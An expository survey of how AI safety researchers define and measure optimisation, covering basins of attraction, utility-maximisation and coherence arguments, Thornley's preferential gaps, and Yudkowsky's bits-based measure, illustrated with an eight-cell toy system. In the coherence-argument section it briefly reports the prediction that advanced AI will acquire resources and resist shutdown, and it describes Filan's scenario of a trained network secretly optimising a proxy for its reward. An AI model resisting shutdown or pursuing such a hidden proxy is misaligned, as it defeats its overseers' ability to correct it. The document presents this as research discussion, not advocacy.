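# Definitions of optimisation in AI safety: utility maximisation, basins of attraction and orderings of states

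## What a definition of optimisation has to separate

Researchers in AI safety use "optimisation" to mean the movement of a system into a small part of the range of conditions it could have been in. This includes the computer scientist's sense, in which an optimisation algorithm is a program that finds the minimum or maximum of a function, and the engineer's, in which optimising a nail factory means getting more nails for the same money. It also includes biological evolution, people carrying out their plans, and AI systems that pursue goals. It is an open question whether one definition can cover all of these without also covering everything else. Such a definition would have to identify what a gradient-descent program, a building crew and a rocket have in common that bouncing billiard balls lack.

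The program, the crew and the billiard balls come from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020). The program computes the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts from a guess, x = 1, and repeatedly moves x a small step down the slope of the function (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² equals 2. If someone pauses the program halfway and overwrites the current guess with 5, the program still arrives at 1.414. Most software would not recover from a change like that. The building crew works in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint, and if someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, the crew rebuilds them the next day. But if someone moves one of the billiard balls a few inches while the balls are still rolling, they will probably come to rest in a quite different arrangement.

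The rocket comes from Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023). It stands on an imaginary barren planet with samples aboard and is programmed to fly them to Earth. Altair is struck that the samples end up in one very specific place, when they could have ended up almost anywhere on the planet or in space.

The two candidate answers so far, recovery from disturbance and arrival at an improbable state, are different properties. A lottery winner has reached an improbable and desirable state but has no tendency to return to it if disturbed. A ball in a bowl returns to the bottom every time it is pushed away, but anyone who has seen the bowl would expect it to end up there.

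Work on defining optimisation has a practical aim. Altair leads Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety that looks for a mathematical account of what an agent is. *Defining optimization*, on Dovetail's research wiki, attributes the danger of powerful AI systems to their ability to optimise their environment strongly, and gives this as the motive for the work. In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Altair lists the question of how to tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an optimiser or an agent, and suggests that an answer could help with safety evaluations.

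Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, describes an accident that such a test might prevent. A programmer uses reinforcement learning to select a neural network that earns high reward in some environment. Unknown to the programmer, the network is itself optimising, choosing actions that score well on a measure that has so far tracked the reward. After deployment, actions that score well on that measure may no longer earn high reward. Filan would like a definition that somebody could check against the source code, since a main purpose of the definition is to avoid running such systems. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

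Dovetail states that no formal definition of an optimising system is currently accepted, and that people tend to feel they know optimisation when they see it. The group also distinguishes defining optimisation from detecting it. A definition could settle in principle whether a system is optimising without providing a workable way to find out, so Dovetail also wants practical methods, possibly approximate, for determining whether a system is optimising, what for, and how strongly.

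### States, rules and rankings

A *state*, which Flint calls a "configuration", is a complete description of a system at one moment. For five point-like particles bouncing in a box, it consists of three coordinates of position and three of velocity for each particle, thirty numbers in all. A *dynamical system* is a set of states together with a rule that determines which state follows which. The square-root program is a dynamical system whose states are the possible values of x and whose rule is the gradient step. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states the system passes through. With Flint's step size, the program's trajectory begins 1, 1.004, 1.008.

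The rule must give a next state for every state, but it may send two different states to the same one. If it never did, a system with finitely many states and a fixed rule would always return to where it began, so it could never settle anywhere new.

An *attractor* is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then stay in, and its *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states that lead there. The *basin of attraction* entry in the Santa Fe Institute's glossary of complexity science compares this to a drainage basin, where surface water runs towards the lowest point. For the square-root program, √2 is an attractor. Its basin contains 5 but not −5, because from −5 the guess moves to −√2, where the function is equally low. Flint's remark that the first guess can be any number is therefore slightly too broad. Words like "nearby" and "approach" presuppose some notion of closeness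 between states. As Altair points out in *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, a definition built on attractors therefore needs a state space with a topology, the mathematical structure that gives such words a meaning.

An *ordering* ranks states from worse to better, without requiring any notion of closeness between them. Altair's example is a person who likes blue better than green, green better than red, and is indifferent between all the other colours. Any two states must be comparable, ties are allowed, and if a ranks below b and b below c, then a must rank below c. The ranking need not be anyone's preference. For a probe rolling into a crater, the relevant ordering is "lower is better".

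A *utility function* contains more information than an ordering, because it gives every outcome a number and so gives the gaps between outcomes a size. Suppose one person gives blue, green and red the utilities 10, 9 and 0, and another gives them 10, 1 and 0. Both people order the colours the same way, but they choose differently between green for certain and a coin toss between blue and red. The toss has an average utility of 5 for both, so the first person takes green and the second takes the toss. Altair thinks the purpose of utilities is to decide between uncertain outcomes, and that measuring optimisation does not require them.

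To yield a number, the measurement requires a *probability distribution*, which divides a total probability of one among the possible states, as a fair die gives one sixth to each face. Altair's crater example shows why the choice of distribution needs care. Probes dropped through the fog of an unmapped planet all roll to a few spots. This would surprise an observer in orbit, but someone with a map of the craters would expect it. The unit of measurement is the *bit*, and each bit halves the remaining possibilities. Learning that a card drawn from a full pack is a spade gives two bits, because the first rules out the red cards and the second rules out the clubs.

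### Three kinds of triviality

The arbitrary-target problem is that, whatever a system does, some goal exists that it achieved exactly. Once the billiard balls have come to rest, for example, someone could claim that this arrangement was the target, and nothing in the balls' behaviour would refute the claim. Dovetail compares the problem to the argument that any sequence of choices maximises some utility function. The group does not think it seriously threatens a definition of optimisation, but does think a good definition has to clear it up. Altair, replying to a reader of his draft, called it important but already solved. A definition that accepts any target that fits the outcome still fails, because it counts every system as an optimiser.

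A passive constraint has a natural target but is not an optimiser. Water in an open bottle can spill or evaporate and end up almost anywhere. In Filan's example, a cap keeps the water in the bottle. The cap greatly restricts where the water can go, so a definition based only on the size of that restriction will count it as an optimiser. But the cap did not put the water in the bottle, and it would not bring in a molecule that was outside.

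A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is harder to dismiss than the capped bottle, because it moves and ends up in the same spot from a wide range of starting places. Dovetail observes that most attempts at a definition will include such simple attractors, although most people are interested in optimisation because it is unusual or impressive. The group tends to "bite this bullet" and count the ball as optimisation. Flint also counts it, as a weak case. One reader of Altair's draft suspected that a solar flare would qualify too, and Altair agreed that it probably would, reasoning that optimisation is the weaker notion and agency the one to worry about. People agree about what the ball does but differ over how much they want the word to cover. The capped bottle is a different sort of problem, because hardly anyone wants to include it.

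A requirement that solves one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. Requiring somebody to name the target in advance excludes the billiard balls, since nobody could have named that arrangement beforehand. It does not exclude the capped bottle, because "the water is in the bottle" is easy to name in advance. Requiring the system to start outside its target and move in excludes the capped bottle, but not the ball, which starts up on the valley's side. It also fails to exclude the billiard balls if their target can be picked afterwards. Requiring complicated machinery would exclude the ball, but not a billiard table with a complicated robot flailing at random beside it, even though its only target is one that somebody made up afterwards.

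### Optimising systems, optimisers and agents

Dovetail's *Optimizer* warns against inferring that wherever optimisation occurs, some thing must be doing it. The group calls a whole system an *optimising system* if it counts as optimising under whatever definition is being used, and calls a part of the system an *optimiser* if the optimisation can be attributed to that part. Flint contrasts a robot moving a vase, where the robot is plainly the part doing the optimising, with a growing tree, where Flint can find no part that does the optimising as opposed to undergoing it.

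Dovetail offers a rough way of finding an optimiser. If two states of a system differ only in one region, and one leads to optimisation while the other does not, that is good evidence that the optimisation belongs to that region. It is hardly proof, though. A car with a broken fuel pump won't reach its destination, but few people would say that a working pump steers the car there.

The notion of an *agent* is narrower still. In Altair's agenda, an agent is an entity that does something like maximising a utility function, with something like a model of the world and a boundary through which inputs and outputs pass. Dovetail's *Optimization* treats agents as a special type of optimisation process, and an especially dangerous one, because an agent is "trying" to bring about the changes it makes and a ball is not. It counts an agent as an optimiser only if the agent succeeds. Altair starts with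 the broader notion of optimisation because he expects the really dangerous AI systems to be agents, and thinks agents will be easier to understand once researchers agree about optimisation. *Risks from Learned Optimization* reserves "optimiser" for a system that searches internally among possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it, which means that neither the tree nor the ball contains one. Altair quotes this definition in order to set it aside.

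### A marker on eight cells

Craters and building crews are too complicated to calculate with, so a smaller example is useful for comparing definitions. It has eight cells in a row, numbered 1 to 8 from left to right, and a marker on one of them. The state is the number of the cell that holds the marker. Four rules for moving the marker give four different systems.

| Rule | What happens at each step | A trajectory from cell 3 | Optimising, intuitively? |
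|---|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | The marker moves one cell right; at 8 it stops | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8, … | Yes |
| FROZEN | The marker stays where it is | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | No |
| LOOP | The marker moves one cell right; from 8 it goes back to 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, … | No |
| WALL | The marker moves left or right with equal chance, but stays put if the end of the row or a wall between cells 4 and 5 is in the way | 3, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, … (one of many) | No |

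Under WALL, the marker always starts in one of cells 1 to 4, and the wall keeps it there. If someone moved it over the wall to cell 6, the wall would keep it on that side instead. WALL is also the only one of the four rules that is stochastic, meaning that the present state fixes only the probabilities of the next one. The other three are deterministic.

SLOPE is the one most readers would call optimising, because the marker ends on cell 8 wherever it starts. It is also a simple attractor, like the ball in the valley but with only eight positions, so anyone who denies that the ball optimises will deny it of SLOPE too. WALL corresponds to the capped bottle. FROZEN and LOOP test whether a definition allows arbitrary targets, because one can always declare that a motionless marker's target is the cell it occupies, or that a circling marker's target is to circle.

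Some of these systems look alike to an observer who sees too little of them. If the marker starts on cell 1, LOOP and SLOPE produce the same trajectory for seven steps, and differ only at the eighth, when LOOP sends the marker back to the beginning. Dovetail raises a related difficulty about physical systems whose trajectories eventually spread out over all the available states, and concludes that optimisation may be a temporary property of a trajectory. On that view, one could say that LOOP optimises for a while. An observer who arrives late and finds the marker on cell 8 cannot tell whether SLOPE moved it there or FROZEN left it where somebody had put it.

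The row of cells contains no robot or other part that we could say moves the marker. The example can therefore test whether a definition picks out the right optimising systems, but not whether the definition can identify an optimiser inside one.

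## Utility maximisation and the claim that it fits any behaviour (1944 to 2024)

The oldest candidate definition of optimisation, from decision theory, is that a system optimises if it acts as though it were maximising a utility function. Its mathematical basis is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. The theorem gives the conditions under which a single utility function can represent a set of preferences.

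The preferences are between *lotteries*. A lottery gives each possible outcome a probability, and an outcome that is certain counts as a lottery too. If X and Z are lotteries, pX + (1 − p)Z is the lottery that leads to X with probability p and to Z otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives an exact statement of the theorem in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). It has four conditions, or axioms:

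- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third lottery into both options does not change the preference.
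- *Continuity.* If the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, and some other lottery between X and Z is worse. However bad Z is, a small enough risk of it is worth taking to get X instead of Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes lottery X at least as much as lottery Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility as Y. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability.

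When there are finitely many outcomes, utilities can be defined as probabilities. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The person in the earlier colour example, whose utilities for blue, green and red were 10, 9 and 0, is indifferent between green and a 90 per cent chance of blue with red otherwise, so green has utility 0.9. A coin toss between green and red is equally good if that gamble replaces green, which gives a 45 per cent chance of blue with red otherwise. The toss therefore has utility 0.45, the average of 0.9 and 0.

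The utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 describe the same preferences as 10, 9 and 0, or 30, 28 and 10. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which lottery has the highest average utility. The theorem therefore fixes u only up to a choice of unit and zero point, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The ratios between gaps are the same on every scale, so green is always nine times as far above red as blue is above green.

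### From preferences to a definition

The theorem takes an agent's preferences as given, but a rocket or a gradient-descent program cannot state its preferences, so a definition of optimisation has to infer them from behaviour. If a system could have brought about either X or Y, and brought about X, it counts as liking X at least as much as Y. Economists call preferences inferred this way *revealed preferences*. A system then optimises if its behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function. The system does not have to store the function or calculate with it, so the definition can cover both a building crew and a square-root program.

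Many AI safety researchers also thought they had reason to expect capable systems to meet this definition. Suppose an agent prefers blue to green, green to red and red to blue, strongly enough to pay a penny for each swap. Starting with red, it pays for green, pays again for blue, and pays a third time to get red back. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. People who use a *coherence argument* generalise from such cases. They conclude that an agent will give up things it values and get nothing in return unless it acts as an expected utility maximiser, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would not let this happen. Thornley traces this argument in AI safety to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro. People who use it typically then predict that such an AI will have goals, acquire resources and resist being shut down.

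### A utility function for every behaviour

The definition is too broad because every system meets it. For any system, we can define a utility function U that assigns 1 to the system's complete history and 0 to every other possible history. No history has a utility above 1, so the system maximised U by producing the history it did. This proof works whatever the system did. It is the arbitrary-target problem with a utility function in place of a target.

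A similar proof works for a *policy*, a rule that gives an agent's action for every possible history so far. The utility function awards one point for each step on which the agent does what the policy prescribes and none for other steps, so an agent that follows the policy gets every available point. If departing from the policy once could prolong the agent's run, the agent might gain more points later than it lost. Awarding no points after the first departure prevents this. A system that moves at random scores 1 with certainty if the utility function assigns 1 to every history its rule allows.

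None of this contradicts von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Independence and Continuity constrain choices between gambles, and the record of what a system did in a deterministic world contains no gambles. Transitivity still applies, but no observed behaviour can violate it, because no complete history occurs twice. Even an agent caught in a money pump need not violate it, since "red at noon" and "red at one o'clock, three pennies poorer" belong to different histories, and the agent may have preferred the second.

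In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the policy version of this proof against the coherence argument. He granted that a superintelligent agent would look to people like an expected utility maximiser, because they should not expect to notice incoherence that the agent could notice too, but he denied that anything about goals follows from this. One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches, driven by motors wired to a random number generator. The robot maximises some utility function, as everything does, but its behaviour is not goal-directed in any ordinary sense. Nobody can run a money pump on it either, because it does not seem to have any preferences to exploit.

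One reader objected that a robot that twitches at random could still be a threat, because it might seize resources to avoid breaking down. Shah agreed that this would be true of a superintelligent robot trying to twitch as much as possible, but replied that the random robot isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down and stops twitching, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns 1 to its breaking down at that moment.

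Shah thought that people probably would build goal-directed AI, but he argued that this is a prediction about what people will build, and that no theorem about coherence can replace it. Some of his critics accepted the mathematics but said that he had misread the argument. On their reading, it starts by assuming that an agent has goals and concludes that expected utility is the right model for it. Others argued that a training process that grades an AI on later outcomes will tend to eliminate behaviour that goes round in circles, whether or not some utility function over histories fits that behaviour.

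Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, also disagreed with Shah. She uses "goal-directed" for an agent that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is a pressure towards such behaviour, which is a weaker claim than that coherence guarantees it. Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts that every object in the universe perfectly maximises some utility function. He argues, however, that something's behaviour will seem goal-directed to you if it is a good idea for you to model it as an expected utility maximiser. Modelling the twitching robot this way is not useful. Under this definition, the test is whether assuming a goal helps to predict behaviour, not whether a suitable utility function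 exists.

### What utility may depend on

The proof works only if the utility function can depend on the whole history. An obvious fix is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, with no record of past actions included in that state. This rules out a function that rewards each twitch as it happens.

Such restrictions do exclude some utilities that look reasonable. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up, and each route that mixes levels has its own utility. No rewards in a fixed process with only three states can reproduce these utilities. In such a process, the value of a state is the reward for the next step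 plus the discounted value of whatever follows. The same continuation must therefore have the same value however the agent reached it, but utilities assigned to whole routes need not follow that rule.

*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* starts from the idea that a coherent AI is near-optimal for some reward function. This idea alone excludes no policy, because every policy is optimal for some function that rewards pairs of states and actions. Bowling, Martin and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examine the related claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. They set out to specify exactly what a goal must be like for the claim to hold.

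Shah replied that the proposed repair needs to be justified. Utility functions over states leave out things people care about, such as how an outcome came about, and he saw no reason to assume that an AI's preferences would take this form. One critic suggested a compromise, treating two histories as the same outcome if no optimisation process is ever likely to distinguish between them. All random sequences of twitches would then probably count as one outcome. This may work in an argument about AI risk, but it would make a definition of optimisation circular, because the criterion already refers to optimisation processes.

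### Gaps in preferences

Thornley disputes an earlier step in the coherence argument, the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid *dominated* strategies, meaning those that leave it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. He reviewed the results cited as coherence theorems and found none that proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show that a bookmaker can exploit certain patterns of belief, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

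Thornley's main target is Completeness. An agent offered either a Fabergé egg or its long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If it still prefers neither, it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent its preferences, because two utilities must be either equal, which means indifference, or unequal, which means a preference.

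In the standard money pump against such an agent, A is the egg with a dollar, A− is the egg alone and B is the album. The agent starts with A and can keep it or give it up for a choice between B and A−. Since it does not prefer A to B, it may give up A, and since it does not prefer B to A−, it may then take A− and so lose a dollar. But its preferences do not require it to make both moves. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one already turned down, so an agent that has given up A will take B. He proves that this policy blocks every money pump for Completeness. The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

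In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader called the title straightforwardly wrong and said that Thornley needed a stronger case against Completeness and against other possible routes to the same conclusion. Part of this dispute is about what counts as a "coherence theorem". The policy itself is harder to dismiss, and it is enough to show that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility.

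Shah's conclusion that every behaviour maximises some utility function is compatible with Thornley's that an agent with preferential gaps can fail to maximise one, because the two count different things as outcomes. Thornley's outcomes are eggs, albums and gambles over them. An agent following his policy will refuse A− if it has previously given up A, but might accept A− if A had never been on offer. No utility function over eggs and albums can account for this dependence on past offers, but one over complete histories easily can.

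### A theorem about final states

The debate continued for years, much of it on the forum LessWrong, where an index called *Coherence Arguments* lists more than a dozen posts. In one of them, from June 2024, a user called sunwillrise asked *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* In August 2024 the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which proves a small result of the kind in dispute.

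The agent chooses an action at each step, and its state and action fully determine the next state. Only the state at a final time T has value. If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal and the problem is trivial. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in that trivial case. The simplest example is the policy of always staying in the same state when the agent could move to any state at any step. If staying is optimal for an agent that starts in state 1, state 1 must be at least as good as all the others. The same holds for every other starting state, so all states must be equally good.

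The general proof works backwards from time T. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state reachable from it. An optimal policy always moves to a state with the highest value available. Suppose the agent could move to either A or B from two different states, and it moves to A from one and to B from the other. Then A must be worth at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, so the two are equal. The final states the agent goes on to reach from A and from B must therefore also be equal in value. If a chain of such equalities links all the final states, only a constant utility function fits. If not, the remaining choices contain no cycles, and ranking the groups of tied states gives a non-constant function that fits.

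Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence concerns utility "over some specific stuff". If they had allowed arbitrary rewards along the way, every policy would again have been optimal for something. They compare this to electric fields, where a suitable arrangement of charges can produce any field, but only certain fields are possible in a region without charges. They remark that Shah, by his own account, knew the triviality claim was misleading in isolation and had used it to make a different point. Their proof involves no trades or exploiter, and they say it extends easily to approximately optimal policies.

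The theorem is also limited to agents that see the whole state and face no uncertainty, so they never have to weigh a gamble. One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* thought it assumed most of what it should prove, because it starts with values on outcomes when the usual aim is to derive those values from preferences. Another limit is that a state containing a complete record of the past is in effect a history. Two different routes then never lead to the same state, so the agent never faces the same choice twice and cannot contradict itself. A later reviewer of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, who uses it to explain what coherence requires, accepts that what counts as an agent working against its own goals depends on what those goals are about and what its environment is like.

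### Utility on the eight cells

Before asking what the marker in the eight-cell example maximises, we have to decide what else it could have done. Suppose that at each step it could stay, move one cell left or right, or go from cell 8 to cell 1, as LOOP does. It has ten steps, enough to reach any cell from any other. A utility function of the final cell fits a rule if, from each of the eight starting cells, the rule brings the marker to a cell with the highest utility.

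| Rule | Final cell after ten steps | Utility functions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | Cell 8, from every start | Any in which no cell beats cell 8, such as "higher is better" |
| FROZEN | The starting cell | Only constants |
| LOOP | Two cells further round than the start | Only constants |
| WALL | Any cell on the starting side of the wall | Only constants if the marker could have crossed; otherwise any that is constant on each side |

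FROZEN is the stay-put policy from the toy theorem. LOOP fails for the same reason. It ends on cell 5 when it starts from cell 3, and on cell 6 when it starts from cell 4. Across the eight starts it ends once on each cell, so every cell would have to be the best.

SLOPE passes, although we can't tell from its behaviour exactly what it maximises. A function that gives 1 to cell 8 and 0 to the rest fits just as well as "higher is better". A function that makes cell 1 the second-best cell also fits, unless SLOPE must also make the best move when time is short. With one step left, SLOPE moves from cell 3 to cell 4, so cell 4 must be at least as good as cell 3. The same reasoning applies to each pair of neighbouring cells, which rules out any function that falls at any point from left to right.

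Whether WALL counts as an optimising system depends on whether the wall limits what the marker could have done or is just part of how the marker behaves. If the marker could have crossed but never does, all eight cells must have equal value, because the marker ends on the left from some starts and on the right from others, and it can wander randomly to any cell on its side. If crossing is impossible, cells on opposite sides are never alternatives. A function that gives 1 to cells 1 to 4 and 0 to cells 5 to 8 then fits perfectly, and WALL counts as an optimising system even though the marker only wanders randomly.

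The utility function must not be constant, because every rule maximises a constant. It must also depend only on the final cell, because a non-constant function of the whole history could reward only what happened, and that would fit any rule. The same function must fit all eight starts, because if somebody watched FROZEN only from cell 3, a function that gave 1 to cell 3 and 0 to the others would fit. If the state recorded the starting cell along with the present one, FROZEN would perfectly maximise "finish where you began", which is not an absurd goal.

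Even with these choices made, the definition can only establish whether a system maximises a utility function, not how strongly it optimises. In a row of a million cells, SLOPE still maximises "higher is better", as it did with eight, although it now picks out one cell in a million instead of one in eight. The gain in utility cannot measure this difference, because the theorem leaves the unit of utility arbitrary.

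## Optimisation measured by improbable outcomes, and the bottle-cap objection (2008 to 2019)

A measure of optimisation should give SLOPE a higher score in a row of a million cells than in a row of eight. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a measure that does this, using a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes. If there are finitely many outcomes, Yudkowsky divides the number that rank at least as high as the actual outcome by the total number. The result is the probability that an outcome chosen uniformly at random would rank at least as high as the actual one.

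For most optimisation processes this probability is extremely small. As Yudkowsky points out, somebody who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. He therefore converts the probability to bits. If the process reaches outcome x, its score is

−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the *reference distribution*, the probabilities of the outcomes before anyone credits any optimisation. The best of eight equally likely cells scores 3 bits and the best of a million scores 19.9.

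The formula uses only an ordering, so the arbitrary unit of utility no longer matters. The bits for independent achievements can also be added. If two separate markers each reach cell 8 in their own rows, the chance of doing that well at random is 1 in 64, or 6 bits.

Yudkowsky compares the score to a fall in entropy, or disorder, measured only over the things somebody cares about. Suppose a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and you don't know which way it is set. You can force it to "saved", but the second law of thermodynamics requires you to release a little waste heat. Total entropy doesn't fall, but you care about the switch and not about the heat. If you cared equally about every detail of both, doing this couldn't leave you better off.

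### Bits on the eight cells

With equal probabilities for the eight cells, the scores depend on the ranking and on when somebody looks.

| Rule | Ranking | Cell reached | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | Higher is better | 8 | 1/8 | 3 |
| LOOP | Higher is better | 8, at one step in eight | 1/8 | 3 |
| LOOP | Higher is better | 3 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| FROZEN | Cell 3 best, the rest tied | 3 | 1/8 | 3 |
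| WALL | Cells 1 to 4 tied above cells 5 to 8 | Any of 1 to 4 | 4/8 | 1 |

The formula scores a single outcome, so LOOP gets as many bits as SLOPE whenever its marker is on cell 8. Averaging over all eight starting cells separates them. After ten steps, SLOPE scores 3 bits from every start, while LOOP averages 1.09. A marker placed on a random cell also averages 1.09 rather than 0, because scores are never negative. Averaging also solves the problem with FROZEN, as long as the ranking stays the same for every start. It doesn't help with WALL, which scores 1 bit every time even though the wall only keeps the marker where it already was.

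Yudkowsky saw that the choice of ranking was a problem. After 30 coin flips, someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, which would make the result count as 30 bits of optimisation. His answer is to ask whether the claim shortens the description of what happened. Someone who is told what a mind wants and how powerful it is should then need less information about the events themselves, and the reduction should be greater than the length of the mind's description. Calling the 30 flips a goal doesn't shorten anything, since stating the goal takes as long as listing the flips.

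He adds that a system should be described as optimising only if no better description leaves optimisation out. If a coin always comes up heads, there is no need to say that it *wants* to. He thinks talk of optimisation is useful when people can disturb a system and can't predict its steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. He acknowledges that this makes the test depend on the observer, because a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being as we predict a machine. The test would also rule out SLOPE, since "it moves right until it reaches cell 8" is a complete and very short description.

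When a mind's preferences are unknown, Yudkowsky would infer them from part of the evidence and the mind's power from another part, then check both against what happens next. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 LessWrong discussion, one reader suggested scoring a system against every possible goal and taking the highest result. The reader immediately noted that, by this measure, everything would have the goal of obeying the laws of physics and would achieve it perfectly.

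An outcome's score measures how unlikely chance is to do at least as well. Yudkowsky links a high score to strong evidence of an optimiser, but the strength of the evidence also depends on how likely the outcome is when an optimiser is present. As a commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out, if any optimiser present were known in advance to achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would count against there being one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 attempts.

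### Improbable compared with what?

Yudkowsky describes the reference distribution as the probabilities "in the absence of optimization". This can be hard to apply, because the score depends on whether SLOPE's own rule counts as part of the background. If all eight cells are equally likely, SLOPE scores 3 bits, but if the background includes its rule, the marker is certain to reach cell 8 and SLOPE scores zero.

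The opening post of *How to measure optimisation power* criticises the phrase "a million random tries" as unclear. Later that year Altair tried to formalise the measure, and *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) calls his attempt promising but inconclusive. Altair could not work out how to specify the world without the optimisation process. It could mean a world where the matter that makes up the process is missing, one where that matter is present but does nothing, or one where the process never existed. He found such a world easier to imagine for an AI in a sealed box than for evolution or a forest fire.

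One reader proposed a baseline in which random noise replaces the process's output. For an AI connected to the world by a single network cable, every signal it could have sent would be equally likely. The reader liked that this separates optimisation from physical power. A paralysed person wouldn't score lower for failing to raise an arm if no signal from the brain could have raised it.

Altair replied that natural selection and forest fires have no obvious output to randomise. He also doubted that noise is a neutral baseline. A car with random signals going to its controls will jerk about and hit things, so measured against that baseline, a parked car would appear highly optimised even though it does nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates Yudkowsky's formula with a "default distribution", which may describe either what happens if nobody acts or what follows from some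 default action.

Even with a baseline of equal probabilities, the score depends on what counts as one outcome. Suppose the marker can lie face up or face down on cell 8, but only face up on the other cells. This gives nine states, two of them on cell 8, so reaching that cell scores 2.17 bits instead of 3, although the marker moves as before. Yudkowsky discusses a related difficulty with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their work once, but the program has to find good moves in every game. If every game counts separately, the bits keep accumulating for as long as it plays.

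The score also leaves out how much better the outcome is. *How to measure optimisation power* comments that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A reader replied that the small gain is due to the problem. Suppose every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to get at least 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add at most 0.01. That seems right, but it means that the size of an AI's effects can't be inferred from its bits alone.

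The same discussion turned to resources, because the formula has no term for time, memory or the number of attempts. One participant complained that a "brain-dead algorithm" that tries every possibility would get full marks. Another replied that the score depends on the outcome the system actually achieves, so an AI scores zero if somebody smashes it after a year while it is still searching. The participants came close to agreeing that the score belongs to a particular system, including its hardware and power supply, and not to an algorithm in the abstract.

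The score still doesn't distinguish easy problems from hard ones. Another participant compared two tasks. In one, the system is given x and z and has to find a y such that x + y = z, which only takes subtraction. In the other, it is given a logical formula and has to set each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true, and nobody knows an efficient method that works for every formula. The two tasks can have the same chance of being solved by guessing, and then solving either one earns the same number of bits.

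Yudkowsky had accepted a similar point in 2008, when a reader compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many. He treated the difference as one of effort, which he wanted to keep separate from optimisation power because a problem that is hard for one kind of search may be trivial for another.

### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018 Filan challenged the idea of defining optimisation by comparison with a baseline. Under such definitions, a system optimises an objective function to the extent that the function gets a much higher value than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. He includes Yudkowsky's and Caspar Oesterheld's definitions in this group.

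A bottle cap fits such a definition very well, but Filan, who credits the example to the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, regards the cap as just a rigid object that some optimiser designed to keep the water in. He admits that the example isn't very compelling against Yudkowsky, because describing the cap as "a rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler than describing it as an optimiser. He is uncomfortable with this reply, though, because he thinks a system should still count as an optimiser even if it pursues its objective badly, in complicated ways that anyone could predict from its source code.

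Filan's other example is his liver, which is too complicated for a short mechanical description. He would die and earn nothing without it, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be if the liver were absent or behaved very differently. It is also hard to imagine anything the liver could do that would make him much richer, as long as the rest of his body works as it does. The liver is therefore doing an excellent job of optimising his bank balance under the definition. Filan thinks it is more correct to say that the liver detoxifies substances, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion.

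He can explain the liver's connection with money without giving it a financial goal. The liver was produced by evolution, which he calls a sort of optimisation process for agents that reproduce a lot, and reproducing a lot has much to do with having money. The liver also "sort of optimises" some aspects of digestion, and its owner has to digest food in order to earn. The mistake with the liver is therefore to choose an objective too far along the chain of effects, whereas the mistake with the cap is to credit it with any optimisation at all.

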